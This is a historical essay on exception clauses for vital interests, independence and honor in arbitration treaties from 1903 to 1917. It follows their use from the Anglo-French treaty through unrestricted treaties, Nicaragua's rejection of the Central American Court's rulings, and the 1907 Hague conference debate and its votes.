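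Root was less sure about "vital interests". His view depended on how broadly the phrase was read, and he was willing to exclude from arbitration only interests that went to the life of the nation. *Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States* offers a looser test, that interests called vital are probably political in essence even when they have a legal side. Barclay drew up his own list of vital interests, but concluded that until the term acquired a fixed meaning, any interest was vital if a party chose to call it that.

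The German jurist Wehberg (1913), in *Restrictive Clauses in International Arbitration Treaties*, maintained that arbitration had never settled a dispute over truly vital interests, and he did not think that even the *Alabama* case qualified. But Veeder credits that award with removing a real risk of war. Past cases like this are hard to judge because, once two governments have accepted an award and paid the money, the interests at stake look less vital than they did during the quarrel.

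"Honor" was the vaguest of the three exceptions. The editorial calls it "so indefinite as to be well-nigh meaningless" but still defends the exception, arguing that honor is not a matter for judges. Root disagreed and thought judges could decide most questions supposed to involve honor.

Bryce went further than Root, arguing in 1904 that disputes over honor are the ones that most need a third party. A minister looks weak if he gives way to a rival, but he can defend carrying out an award as keeping the government's word. If Bryce was right, the exception removed the duty to arbitrate where it would have done the most good.

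The usual reply was that two governments could still arbitrate a dispute over honor by special agreement, as in the *Alabama* case. But one of them would then have to propose arbitration in the middle of the quarrel, with no treaty obligation to cite. In April 1908 Bryce, as British ambassador in Washington, signed a treaty with Root that kept the exception for honor against his wishes.

In 1907 Barclay proposed replacing the exceptions for "vital interests" and "national honor" with one for disputes affecting the "internal laws or institutions or independence or territorial integrity" of either state. Outsiders could check more easily whether a dispute concerned a law or a border than whether it affected a nation's honor.

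Under Barclay's formula, France could not have appealed to honor in the Newfoundland dispute. Britain could still have refused to arbitrate, because the French claims affected the colony's laws and arguably Britain's control of its territory. "Internal laws" is also a broad category. Ordinary subjects for arbitration, such as foreigners' complaints about taxes, tariffs or the treatment of their property, usually concern some internal law.

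The Interparliamentary Union, an association of members of national parliaments, suggested another substitute, which Barclay also prints. It kept independence and vital interests but replaced honor with the "sovereign authority" of the countries concerned. A government could probably have invoked that phrase as freely as it could honor.

### Renewals and copies

Britain and France renewed their treaty on the day the first term ended. Cambon and Sir Edward Grey, by then British foreign secretary, exchanged the letters in the UK Treaty Series' *Exchange of Notes between the United Kingdom and France* (1908). They renewed it for another five years in the UK Treaty Series' *Exchange of Notes between the United Kingdom and France* (1913). They changed nothing either time, although the short term had given them two easy opportunities to define the exceptions or say who applied them.

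Both countries also used the formula with other states. In November 1904, The Spectator reported that Lansdowne said he had signed five arbitration treaties and was negotiating two more. The United States made the largest batch. According to *Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States*, the Senate approved twelve treaties between February and May 1908, with France, Switzerland, Mexico, Italy, Britain, Norway, Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Japan and Denmark. All twelve had five-year terms and the same exceptions. Wilson adds two treaties Brazil made with El Salvador and Honduras in 1909.

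If all five of Lansdowne's treaties used the formula, as Barclay's account suggests, these figures give at least nineteen treaties, including the original. The count leaves out France's other treaties and any that Britain signed after November 1904.

Belgium chose not to copy the formula. De Béthune thought the Anglo-French treaty more valuable as a sign of friendship than as an advance on the Hague convention. In his view, its duty to arbitrate covered more disputes but bound the parties less, because the negotiators had also strengthened the exceptions. His government preferred to name the subjects for arbitration. It proposed arbitrating disputes over all treaties between the parties, present or future, and claims for damages where both sides had already accepted that compensation was due.

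By June 1905 Belgium had signed seven treaties based on this plan, but its partners narrowed the plan's scope. Besides the damages claims, Russia accepted only disputes over treaties on a few subjects, such as private international law, companies and extradition. Spain excluded disputes that had arisen before the treaty. Greece excluded these too, as well as disputes over future treaties that did not contain their own arbitration clause.

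Belgium's treaties kept exceptions too, though not always for every kind of dispute they listed. In those with Sweden and Norway and with Denmark, the exceptions did not apply to damages claims, so a government that had accepted that it owed compensation could not plead a vital interest to avoid arbitrating the amount. It could still avoid this obligation by denying that it owed anything.

### The Anglo-American treaty of 1908

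Article 1 of the *Arbitration Convention between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (UK Treaty Series, 1908), which Root and Bryce signed on April 4, 1908, repeats Article 1 of the Anglo-French treaty almost word for word. The important changes are in Article 2. The president could make a special agreement only with the advice and consent of the Senate. If the matter affected the interests of a self-governing Dominion, such as Canada, Britain could first seek that Dominion's agreement. Even then, the special agreement would bind neither side until the two governments had confirmed it by an exchange of notes.

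The last provision answered an objection that Germany had raised at The Hague in 1907. The German delegates argued that under a general treaty with the United States, the emperor would have to prepare a special agreement and his signature would bind Germany, while the United States would stay free until the Senate voted. Britain and the United States removed the inequality by leaving both governments free for longer. Bryce recorded that the provision reserved for both governments "the freedom of action" that the American government had under its Constitution.

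*Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States* argues that the clause about the Dominions was superfluous between states, because Britain could consult its Dominions anyway. *Responsible government in the Dominions* treats it as by far the most striking provision for consulting them. The clause put in writing the kind of influence that Newfoundland had already used against agreements with France. A dispute about Canadian waters might now need the consent of both the Canadian government and the United States Senate before arbitrators could hear it, even if neither country pleaded a vital interest.

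Bryce and Root also agreed, in an exchange of notes, to exclude existing money claims and the planned treaty on boundary waters. Despite these restrictions, the two countries used the treaty in 1909, when they made a special agreement under it to arbitrate the North Atlantic fisheries dispute. The US State Department's *Special Agreement for the Submission of Questions Relating to Fisheries* prints the text.

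The 1908 arbitration treaty between the United States and Mexico expressly kept in force an article of their 1848 peace treaty. In that article, each country promised to accept the other's proposal to arbitrate unless it "deemed" arbitration "altogether incompatible with the nature of the difference" or with the circumstances. The article let each country judge for itself whether the exception applied, and it predated the Anglo-French treaty by more than fifty years.

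### Wehberg's classification

Besides treaties with no exceptions, such as the one between Italy and Denmark, Wehberg gave examples of five types of restriction. The examples differ in which disputes the parties agreed to arbitrate and which they excluded.

| Treaty | Disputes covered | Wording of the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Uruguay, ratified 1902 | All controversies | "the fundamental precepts of the Constitution" |
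| Denmark and Spain, ratified 1906 | All differences | "either the vital interests or the independence of the respective countries" |
| Belgium and Denmark, signed 1905 | Listed cases | "either the vital interests or the independence of the contracting countries" |
| Britain and the United States, ratified 1908 | Legal disputes and treaty interpretation | "the vital interests, the independence, or the honor" |
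| Greece and Spain, ratified 1910 | Listed cases | "neither the honor nor the vital interests, the independence nor the sovereignty" |

The treaty between Denmark and Spain went further on paper than the Anglo-French treaty. It did not limit arbitration to legal disputes, and it left honor out of the exceptions. The treaty between Greece and Spain was narrower, limiting arbitration to listed cases and adding sovereignty to the usual exceptions.

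These differences matter less if each government applies the exceptions itself. A Danish minister who could not plead honor could still say that the same dispute involved a vital interest. Greece and Spain probably gained little freedom from the "sovereignty" exception, since a serious threat to sovereignty would already have affected their independence or vital interests. The limits on subject matter probably mattered more, because a government would have found it hard to argue that a boundary dispute fell under a list of commercial treaties.

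Spain's treaty with Uruguay, which predates the Anglo-French one, has the most definite wording. A government that invoked the exception had to identify a fundamental rule in its own constitution, which the other government could also read. Wilson found that constitutional exceptions were common in Latin American treaties, but some states in the region chose looser terms. In 1908 Mexico and Honduras excluded any question that might involve an attack on their "national integrity or dignity".

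Wehberg wanted to simplify the exceptions. The Brazilian jurist Cavalcanti (1914), in a reply also titled *Restrictive Clauses in International Arbitration Treaties*, summarizes Wehberg's proposal as keeping only vital interests and national honor. This would have removed the separate exceptions for independence, sovereignty, constitutional rules and the interests of third states. But if each government still judged its own vital interests, it could have excluded most of those subjects from arbitration on that ground.

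## Treaties that made no exception for honor or vital interests

A few governments signed unrestricted treaties, meaning general arbitration treaties with no exception for vital interests, independence or honor. These treaties are the closest available comparison to the Anglo-French treaty and the treaties modeled on it. If the exceptions mattered, governments bound by unrestricted treaties should have found it harder to refuse arbitration, or faced worse consequences for refusing.

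Few treaties made no exception for honor or vital interests. Myers (1912), in *Revised List of Arbitration Treaties*, counted 154 bilateral arbitration treaties signed since 1899. The clearest unrestricted ones in Europe were Denmark's treaties with the Netherlands, Italy and Portugal, and one between Italy and the Netherlands. In December 1907 five Central American republics went further and gave a standing court jurisdiction over every dispute among them.

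### The Danish and Italian treaties

| Parties | Signed | Ratifications exchanged | Duration | Could one party start alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and the Netherlands | February 12, 1904 | March 8, 1906 | Until denounced | No |
| Denmark and Italy | December 14, 1905 | May 22, 1906 | Until denounced | Yes |
| Denmark and Portugal | March 20, 1907 | October 26, 1908 | Ten years | Apparently not |
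| Italy and the Netherlands | November 20, 1909 | August 26, 1910 | No fixed term | Yes |

The sources give different dates for two of these treaties. Wilson dates the Danish-Portuguese treaty to 1906, and one summary line in Myers's list gives 1905. But Myers's full entry gives a day and place of signature in March 1907, and Barclay also gives 1907. Myers dates the Italian-Dutch treaty November 21, a day later than Wilson and the Dutch government's record, Overheid.nl's *General Arbitration Treaty* (1909).

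Article 1 of the Danish-Italian treaty, which Wehberg prints in *Restrictive Clauses in International Arbitration Treaties*, covered "all differences of whatever nature" that diplomacy had failed to settle, even those arising from events before the treaty. The Italian-Dutch treaty also covered disputes arising from earlier events. Unlike the Anglo-French treaty, neither was limited to legal disputes.

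All four treaties still protected the jurisdiction of national courts. The treaty between Denmark and the Netherlands excluded disputes between a citizen of one country and the government of the other if that government's courts had jurisdiction. Denmark's treaties with Italy and Portugal had a similar rule, but Wilson notes that such a case could still go to arbitration if it depended on the application of a treaty or if the local courts had denied justice. The treaty between Italy and the Netherlands let either party delay arbitration until the national courts had given a final judgment, unless those courts had denied justice.

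The Dutch writer Henri van der Mandere, in *Twee permanente tractaten van arbitrage* (1911), records a fear that the Danish-Dutch rule would become a loophole. The treaty was open to any other state, and Venezuela had a law sending foreigners' claims against the government to Venezuelan courts. If Venezuela joined, it might cite that law to refuse arbitration. The danger was real, but the loophole was narrower than the vital interests clause, because a government using it had to point to a law that the other side could read and could not rely on its own opinion of its interests.

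The treaties differed more in how a case began. The treaty between Denmark and the Netherlands required a special agreement for each dispute under the ordinary Hague rules of 1899, and it was too early to benefit from the remedy adopted in 1907. A Dutch government could therefore still delay arbitration with Denmark by holding up the special agreement, even though it could not refuse on grounds of honor.

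Italy and the Netherlands closed that gap. If they could not agree on the terms of a case, a commission of five would write the special agreement. If one government refused to help appoint the commission, the other could ask the king of Sweden to name one or more arbitrators from the list of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The king could not choose anyone whom either party had put on the list or any national of either country. As van der Mandere observed, a government could not prevent arbitration by obstructing it and would only lose its say in choosing the arbitrators.

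### Partners unlikely to fight

Barclay listed six treaties that he considered unlimited, and noted that all but the one between Argentina and Chile were between states for which war was "a most unlikely contingency". Other sources, however, report exceptions in two of the six. The Argentine-Chilean treaty of 1902 reserved constitutional principles, according to Wilson, and New Zealand Times' *Arbitration* (1907) reported exceptions for constitutional and nationality questions in the treaty between Italy and Argentina. These exceptions strengthen Barclay's point, because the only pair on his list with a serious prospect of war had kept one.

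When the Dutch parliament debated the treaty with Denmark, some members objected that it lacked the usual exceptions and would let foreigners decide the government's conduct in important matters. The foreign minister, Melvil van Lynden, answered that supporters of unrestricted arbitration did not want to stake the nation's existence on fallible judges. They expected that such disputes would hardly arise once states had accepted international justice. The chamber approved the treaty by a large majority, but van der Mandere says that the strongest opposition was to the article letting other states join, because members did not want to extend the terms they accepted with Denmark to every state. When the treaty with Italy came before them without such an article, they put up little resistance.

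The same governments signed restricted treaties with stronger partners. In February 1905, a year after its unrestricted treaty with Denmark, the Netherlands accepted the full vital interests clause in a treaty with Britain (reprinted by the U.S. State Department, 1905). Denmark signed the same formula with Britain in October 1905 (published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, 1906), and seven weeks later signed its unrestricted treaty with Italy. These pairs of treaties do not show which side wanted the exceptions. Britain was using a standard form, and Denmark may simply have accepted the terms it was offered.

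These governments had no such treaty with some of their more dangerous neighbors. Myers lists none between Germany and either Denmark or the Netherlands, and none between Italy and either Austria-Hungary or Turkey, which Italy attacked in 1911.

Barclay's rule did not always hold. Denmark's treaty with Spain of December 1905 kept exceptions, although the two countries were no more likely to fight than Denmark and Portugal. Wilson describes Colombia's 1905 arbitration agreement with Ecuador, its neighbor, as unconditional. A low risk of war made an unrestricted treaty easier to sign, but the habits of the two foreign ministries must have mattered too.

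Barclay's 1917 list of the sixteen cases taken to the Permanent Court of Arbitration includes no dispute between any of the four European pairs, though these countries could have arbitrated elsewhere or later. The two Dutch treaties have remained on the books. Neither the record for the treaty with Italy nor the one for the treaty with Denmark, Overheid.nl's *General Treaty on arbitration* (1904), gives an end date.

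The lack of cases may mean that these governments settled their disputes by diplomacy because each knew that the other could insist on arbitration. More probably, they had few disputes worth arbitrating. Even distant states could have such disputes if they held colonies. The Netherlands and Portugal, for example, took a frontier dispute on the island of Timor to The Hague. Without cases, these four treaties provide almost no evidence of how a government would behave if it stood to lose something it cared about. They do count against the Russian delegation's claim of 1899 that no government would promise in advance to arbitrate disputes over honor or vital interests, since four European governments did so, though with carefully chosen partners.

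### The Central American Court of Justice

Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua created their court by a convention signed in Washington on December 20, 1907, at a conference sponsored by the presidents of the United States and Mexico. Wilson thought the court was perhaps the best example at the time of obligatory jurisdiction without reservations. Unlike the Permanent Court of Arbitration, it had sitting judges, one from each republic, and a government could sue another without first negotiating a special agreement. The republics were neighbors that had recently fought wars and supported one another's rebels, so Barclay's observation about the European treaties does not apply to them.

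The first case between them came within months, in 1908, when Honduras and Nicaragua accused Guatemala and El Salvador of helping a revolt in Honduras. The charge directly touched the defendants' honor, and under the 1903 formula they could have refused to answer it. Guatemala instead submitted a defense, which is listed in The Online Books Page's *More about Corte de Justicia Centroamericana*. The case shows that governments would appear before the court on a question of honor. Because the judges found for the defendants, it does not show whether they would have obeyed an adverse ruling.

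That test came with the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty, which Nicaragua and the United States signed on August 5, 1914. Nicaragua gave the United States a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca, the use of two small Caribbean islands and the exclusive right to build a canal across its territory. Costa Rica and El Salvador each sued Nicaragua over the treaty.

Costa Rica complained in its suit that Nicaragua had sold the canal rights without consulting it, though a boundary treaty of 1858 required Nicaragua to do so before making any canal contract. The two countries share the San Juan River, which was part of one possible canal route. President Cleveland, arbitrating between them in 1888, had listed the injuries that would give Costa Rica more than an advisory voice, such as flooding its land or obstructing the river where it had a right of navigation.

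Nicaragua declined to plead. According to Brown (1917), in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, it denied that the court could hear disputes that had arisen before 1907 and said that, as sole sovereign of the territory, it would not allow judges to examine its canal rights. It also argued that it had sold only an option, so Costa Rica had no grounds for complaint until someone damaged its rights. Brown found little support for this last argument, because it would leave a state unable to object to an injury it could foresee.

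The court ruled for Costa Rica on September 30, 1916, with only the Nicaraguan judge dissenting. (Nicaragua later dated the ruling September 3, but Brown's date matches an International Court of Justice document index.) The majority held that Costa Rica was entitled to a decisive vote on a canal along the San Juan. All the judges agreed that it had no such vote on a route elsewhere that did not affect its rights. The court refused to declare the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty void because it had no jurisdiction over the United States.

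The United States Senate had tried to address such complaints in February 1916 by approving the treaty on the understanding that it was not intended to affect any existing rights of Costa Rica, El Salvador or Honduras. The judges called the intention noble but held that it did not affect the legal relations between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

El Salvador filed suit on August 28, 1916, according to correspondence printed by the U.S. State Department (1916). It argued that an American naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca would endanger it and that the gulf's waters belonged jointly to the three surrounding states. Nicaragua answered that it had granted the base within its own waters and that the court could not judge a contract in which the United States held rights. Honduras, the third state on the gulf, protested that it had never recognized any joint ownership.

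On March 9, 1917, the court ruled that the base threatened El Salvador's security and violated its rights as a co-owner of the gulf. The judges left each state exclusive control of a three-mile coastal belt and treated only the waters farther out as common. They ordered Nicaragua to use every means its own law allowed to restore the legal position that existed before the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty. The order went further than the first ruling, in which the judges had found violations but took no action on the treaty.

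### Nicaragua's refusal and the end of the court

Nicaragua rejected both rulings. In a note to the other four governments dated November 24, 1917, it argued mainly that the judges had exceeded their authority. It cited the Argentine jurist Calvo, who had written that a state may refuse an award when arbitrators go beyond what the parties submitted to them. The note appears in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1917).

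But Nicaragua also pleaded the familiar exceptions. It said that the order to restore the earlier position wounded its honor, independence and sovereignty, which it had never placed under the court's jurisdiction and never could, since that would hand over the nation's vital interests. In effect, Nicaragua was reading into the convention an exception that the five governments had left out. The clerk of the court had already answered this argument in a note of July 1917, writing that such "sacramental formulas" were "banished from the halls of the Central American Court".

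Some of Nicaragua's objections were reasonable. It could hardly restore the old position without breaking its agreement with the United States, and Honduras also disputed the finding of joint ownership. Nicaragua added that if it had really violated El Salvador's rights, the court could reasonably have ordered it to make whatever reparation was possible, as the Guatemalan judge had suggested. This argument would be more convincing if Nicaragua had accepted the first ruling, which had not ordered it to undo the treaty.

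The court closed in 1918, when its ten-year convention expired and the five governments did not renew it. The encyclopedia entry *Central American Court of Justice* blames Nicaragua, whose leaders in effect chose to destroy the treaty system of 1907 rather than accept the court's view of the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty.

### Whether an escape clause would have been better

Nicaragua's conduct looks like good evidence for Barclay's view that a state does better to escape a treaty through the treaty's own provisions than to violate it. If the five republics had copied the 1903 formula, which let each state judge for itself whether an exception applied, Nicaragua could have declared that the canal affected its independence, and Costa Rica's suit would have ended before any hearing. Nicaragua would have kept its limited promise to the court, and the court might have survived to settle smaller disputes.

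An exception for honor or vital interests releases a state only from its promise to go to court. If Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights under the 1858 treaty, pleading a vital interest would not have changed that. Costa Rica would have had the same grievance but no ruling to support it.

The reply to Barclay is that an open breach at least shows who broke the promise. A government that invokes a self-judging clause can deny any breach. Nicaragua had no such clause to invoke, so it had to defy two judgments and defend itself in writing to its neighbors. Costa Rica won a decision, by four judges to one, that its rights had been ignored. The ruling kept some value, since the International Court of Justice's index lists it among the annexes to a much later pleading.

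Nicaragua never admitted a breach, however, so the breach was less clear than this reply implies. A government that cannot invoke an exception can still claim, as Nicaragua did, that the judges exceeded their powers, but it has to specify their error. Anyone could check the claim that national honor lay outside the court's jurisdiction against the convention, which covered every dispute, but there would have been no way to check a bare statement that the canal was a vital interest.

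The two rulings against Nicaragua, both about the same treaty, prove that leaving out the exceptions did not guarantee that a government would obey. They cannot show how often governments without an exception would have obeyed, and Nicaragua was under unusual pressure. To comply, it would have had to take back rights held by the United States, one of the sponsors of the 1907 conference. It might have done so if its treaty partner had been weaker. The vital interests clause might not have saved the court, since Costa Rica and El Salvador might have seen little reason to renew a convention that had not helped them in the dispute they cared about most.

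Barclay's choice between a legal escape and a violation also omits a third option, letting the treaty lapse. Nicaragua could do that because the convention had a ten-year term. But letting a treaty expire takes longer than invoking an exception, and the expiry came too late to stop either suit. Both judgments had been public for at least a year by the time the court closed.

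## The 1907 Hague debate on whether the exceptions left any duty

At the second Hague conference, in 1907, the United States asked every government present to sign a single arbitration treaty with the exceptions that Britain and France had agreed on in 1903. The conference did not adopt a general treaty, but delegates argued openly for weeks about whether a promise with those exceptions obliged anyone to arbitrate. Much of the argument took place in a committee of eighteen delegations, which reported to a commission where all forty-four could vote.

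### The American and Brazilian formulas

The American text, which Hull gives in translation, required states to arbitrate "differences of a judicial kind", above all those about the interpretation of treaties, once diplomacy had failed. It excluded disputes that affected the vital interests, independence or honor of either party, or the interests of other states. Choate, the chief American delegate, said his government wanted a treaty much like those it had negotiated with ten countries in 1904. Those treaties had never taken effect because the branches of the US government that make treaties had quarreled.

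The Americans expressly let each signatory decide whether an exception applied, a point that Lansdowne and Cambon had left open. A signatory that was refused arbitration could hardly have complained of anything except bad faith.

Only the Dominican Republic proposed a treaty with no exceptions, and the committee agreed unanimously not to discuss it, since the conference was certain to reject it. Brazil's plan, which came next, covered every kind of dispute, not only legal ones, but excepted those affecting independence, territorial integrity, essential interests, domestic laws or institutions, and the interests of third parties. Several delegates objected that the parties alone would interpret these exceptions, so arbitration would be obligatory in name only. Martens, the Russian delegate, added that Brazil's exceptions would have excluded most of the disputes decided in fifty-five arbitral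 awards of the nineteenth century.

The complaint about self-judging applied equally to the American text, yet the same committee later approved that text by 14 votes to 2. Germany and Austria-Hungary voted against it, and Belgium and Greece abstained.

Martens's historical test distinguishes the two plans more clearly. As he had pointed out in 1899, most disputes that governments had sent to arbitration were claims for money damages. A foreigner's complaint about an arrest or a seized cargo often depends on local law, so Brazil's exception for domestic laws could have covered it. Few such claims affect a nation's vital interests, so the American exceptions, read in good faith, left more disputes to arbitrate than Brazil's did. The test is limited, however, because governments had usually agreed to those arbitrations after the dispute arose, and neither set of exceptions would have stopped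 them from doing so again.

### The German case against the treaty

Kriege told the committee that Germany would vote against every proposal for a world treaty of obligatory arbitration. He argued first that the exceptions for honor, independence and vital interests made the proposals obligatory in name only. He added that legislatures such as the United States Senate would have to approve each case, making real arbitration even less likely. He said the sponsors' precautions showed how little confidence they had in the scheme. He also thought a world treaty would hold back governments ready to promise more to a single partner.

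Marschall von Bieberstein, the head of the German delegation, repeated the charge before the full commission. In Hull's translation, he said that the obligation "shines on paper, but is eclipsed" the moment someone needs to use it. He also predicted that the treaty would create new disputes about its meaning, often harder to settle than the original ones.

His prediction was reasonable. If one government pleads a vital interest to avoid arbitrating a customs claim, and the other calls the plea dishonest, they have a second dispute, about good faith. That dispute probably affects the first government's honor more than the customs claim did.

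Other German objections had little to do with the exceptions. In *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, Higgins (1909) reports Marschall's warning that arbitrators might give contradictory readings of a convention with many parties, overrule national courts, or require a state to change its laws against the will of its legislature. Higgins, a Cambridge lecturer in international law, thought these arguments applied equally to the proposed International Prize Court, which Germany supported and which would hear appeals about ships captured in war. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) noted the same difficulty, though it judged Marschall's speech the most effective of the debate.

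Marschall also objected to a list of subjects that governments would arbitrate with no exceptions. He said some were too unimportant to include and others too serious to accept without an exception for honor and vital interests. Germany was therefore objecting both to a part of the plan that governments could escape and to a part that they could not. These objections are compatible if no single text can suit every pair of states, as Marschall believed, but together they left no world treaty that Germany would have signed. Choate mocked this, saying that Germany seemed to have sent two first delegates with different voices, and that obligatory arbitration was for Marschall "an image which he adores in the sky". Marschall replied good-naturedly that the minutes would show he had consistently supported the right kind of obligatory arbitration.

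Several smaller states opposed the plan for nearly the opposite reason. Belgium, Switzerland, Greece and Turkey objected chiefly to giving up the exceptions for even one subject. They evidently thought that the exceptions were worth keeping and that a treaty without them would be binding.

### What the defenders conceded

The treaty's supporters barely contested the legal point. Sir Edward Fry, who had already conceded that the legal bond would be feeble, admitted that a state could easily break it. He still wanted the treaty because he thought a moral ideal gains from being put into legal terms. In Hull's account, the two sides disagreed mostly about whether such a weak promise was worth making.

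Supporters of the American text argued that the exceptions were desirable in themselves and that governments would not sign without them. They added that most bilateral treaties contained similar exceptions, yet states had still arbitrated some disputes under those treaties and would do so under a general one. Choate saw no intelligent reason why states that had already promised arbitration on these terms in bilateral treaties should not do so in a general treaty.

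The record they relied on was short, since the Anglo-French treaty was not quite four years old when the debate ended. Governments had signed many such treaties, which showed that they were willing to promise arbitration but not that they would keep the promise when they expected to lose.

Supporters replied that bilateral treaties had to deal with the same legal problems Marschall raised, such as conflicts with national courts. According to Hull, Louis Renault, a French professor of law, and Luis Drago of Argentina gave the fullest answers. Drago urged the delegates not to be paralyzed by "fear of the subjunctive", meaning fear of everything that might happen but seldom does. He pointed out that the difficulties American statesmen had struggled with were quite different from those the framers of the Constitution had feared. Renault also joined the American delegate Scott in answering criticism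 of the Senate's part in making treaties.

Mérey, the Austro-Hungarian delegate and an opponent, unintentionally gave some support to Fry's belief in moral pressure. Candamo, the Peruvian delegate, had proposed the new rule that let a government offer arbitration through the Hague Bureau. He had in mind the many disputes over honor, independence or essential interests that obligatory arbitration would not cover. Mérey objected that sending such an offer would be "to put a pistol to the breast of the other" government. If Mérey believed that a public offer could coerce a state with no duty to accept, he should also have expected an offer under a signed treaty to put some pressure on a state, even if the treaty allowed it to refuse.

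The exceptions could also have eased that pressure. A government with no arbitration treaty would have to give its own reasons for not arbitrating, while one that had signed the American text could say it was using a right its partner had already accepted. Fry's argument depended on newspapers and parliaments treating that answer as an evasion.

### A list with no exceptions

Supporters also tried to create a duty to arbitrate that no government could escape by pleading honor or vital interests. Portugal proposed a list of eighteen subjects, based on a draft by the Interparliamentary Union. Britain revised it, and Sweden and Serbia made additions. States would arbitrate disputes about treaties on the listed subjects, and certain money claims, without exception.

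The committee accepted the principle of such a list by 13 votes to 5, but had much more trouble deciding what to put on it. It voted on twenty-four classes of dispute. Hull gives exact figures for some of them:

| Class of dispute | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to the sick poor; protection of workers; preventing collisions at sea; weights and measures; measurement of ships; wages and estates of dead sailors (six separate votes, all the same) | 12 | 4 | 2 |
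| The amount of damages, where both sides accept that compensation is due | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Monetary systems | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Patents, trademarks and commercial names | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Only eight classes won the support of a majority of the eighteen delegations. Seven are in the first two rows of the table, and the eighth is copyright. Customs duties, public health rules, posts and telegraphs, emigration and the taxation of foreigners all failed to win a majority, as did two Swedish proposals on money claims, which received nine and seven votes. Another six classes never came to a vote, including railways, extradition, and commerce and navigation.

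The delegates spent longest on commercial treaties, and that debate shows why the list shrank. The sponsors had tried to limit this class to purely legal disputes that did not affect a state's independence or essential interests. Drago pointed out that a treaty on import duties could be legal, political or both. Marschall added that a matter might be legal in theory and become political once two states quarreled over it. A subcommittee sorted commercial treaties into seven kinds, but the same objections applied to each. The delegates could not say in advance which disputes would stay legal, so they agreed most readily on subjects that were unlikely to matter politically.

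German opposition only partly explains the result. Germany and Austria-Hungary voted against every class, while Belgium and Greece always voted no or abstained. The other fourteen delegations could have carried any class they all wanted, but most of them opposed some classes or abstained. The United States voted against including monetary systems, which Holls had removed from the Russian list in 1899.

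The committee of 1899 had provisionally approved including patents, trademarks, posts and telegraphs in that list, but subject to the exception for vital interests and honor. The comparison is rough because the two committees had different members, but it suggests that governments would accept a fairly broad duty to arbitrate if they could invoke such an exception, and only a very narrow one if they could not.

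David Jayne Hill, an American delegate, called the result "a meager list of mainly unimportant subjects" in an article reprinted in *The Second Hague Peace Conference* (Hill, d'Estournelles de Constant and Scott, 1908). Drago had admitted that each subject looked slight on its own, but he compared them to the first shoots of a sapling, which would die if the delegates crushed them. Higgins would also have welcomed the list as practical proof that governments accepted the principle. The list would at least have created a real duty, because a government bound to arbitrate disputes over how ships are measured could not have refused by citing its honor. But few governments would have wanted to refuse such a case, so their compliance would have been little evidence of how they would behave when more was at stake.

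### Germany's own treaties

In his first speech on the subject, Marschall had told the conference that Germany had signed arbitration treaties with Britain and the United States, citing this as proof of its good will. Fry replied that Marschall's criticism of the American text had proved the identical provision in the Anglo-German treaty of July 1904 useless.

Marschall argued in his defense that wording clear enough for a treaty between two states becomes too vague to apply in a treaty among all states. Two governments know each other's geography, trade and history, and can roughly foresee what they might quarrel about. Under a world treaty, the range of possible disputes has no such limits.

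This does not answer Fry. The two German delegates had said that the exceptions left the obligation empty, and exceptions that each party judges for itself are as easy to invoke against one partner as against forty-three. Germany's knowledge of British trade would not have prevented it from pleading a vital interest against an inconvenient British claim. Marschall's worry about unforeseen disputes was also weaker than it sounded, at least for the American text. The exceptions were meant to protect governments against such disputes, and a self-judging clause does so effectively because each government decides for itself whether an exception applies.

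His argument would have been better if he had based it on trust. When each party judges whether its own exceptions apply, the promise is only as reliable as the partner's good faith, and a government that signs treaties one at a time can choose its partners. A treaty among forty-four states would have created 946 pairs of partners at once, while Bourgeois, the French president of the commission, counted only thirty-three permanent arbitration treaties since 1899. Hill described the opponents as states that preferred to deal only with others "on whose responsibility they can rely". Before the commission voted, The Spectator had reported that Germany, Austria-Hungary and Japan would probably refuse any arrangement that took away their choice of partners.

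But a partner's trustworthiness matters only if the promise still has some content to respect despite the exceptions. Marschall therefore could not defend the Anglo-German treaty by appealing to trust without abandoning part of the German case, Kriege's main objection to the clause.

The same argument weakens Fry's case for a world treaty. A British minister might hesitate to offend France with a dishonest plea, but would probably worry less about a distant state whose opinion hardly affected him. The moral weight Fry described would have varied greatly among the 946 pairs.

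### Counting the votes in the commission

Before the commission voted on the main proposals, it removed one more exception from the draft, which covered disputes about extraterritorial rights. Under these rights, foreigners in some countries answered to their own consuls and not to the local courts. China, Persia and Siam said they would not sign a treaty that contained the exception. The American, German and Russian delegations moved to strike it as offensive and unnecessary, and the motion passed by 36 votes to 2, with Britain and France against. The exception probably was unnecessary under the American text, since a power that wanted to protect these privileges could have called them a vital interest.

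Reports of the voting that followed disagree. *Obligatory Arbitration* (1907), a short cable in New Zealand's *Marlborough Express*, gives different figures from *The Spectator*'s, and neither set matches the books.

| Source | Vote reported | What the source says the vote was on |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and Hill | 32 to 9, with 3 abstentions | The whole draft |
| Hull | 35 to 9 | The American text, with exceptions |
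| Hull | 33 to 11 | The principle of a list without exceptions |
| Hull | 31 to 13 | The proposed list |
| Marlborough Express | 31 to 9, with Japan and Italy abstaining | The proposals as a whole |
| The Spectator | 30 to 6, with 4 abstentions and 4 absent | The proposed convention |

The vote on the whole draft was 32 to 9, with 3 abstentions. Higgins, who cites the official proceedings, lists the opponents as Germany, Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro, Romania, Switzerland and Turkey. Italy, Japan and Luxembourg abstained. These totals account for all forty-four delegations, and Hill, who attended the conference, gives the same ones.

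Hull also worked from the official record, but he reports the votes on separate parts of the draft and appears to count abstentions as votes against. Each pair of totals he gives adds up to forty-four, although he says that Japan, Luxembourg and Montenegro always abstained. He likewise reports the committee's vote on the American text, which was 14 to 2 with 2 abstentions, as "fourteen to four". If he is right about the three abstainers, no more than six delegations voted against the American text in the commission. He and Higgins differ over Montenegro, which Higgins lists as voting against the whole draft.

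The newspaper cable is close to the official result, leaving out only two delegations. The Spectator's figures are harder to explain because it names China among the opponents and omits Belgium and Bulgaria. The Spectator dates the debate to Saturday, October 5, while the cable on the final vote is dated October 8, so the Spectator may have reported an earlier vote on one part of the draft.

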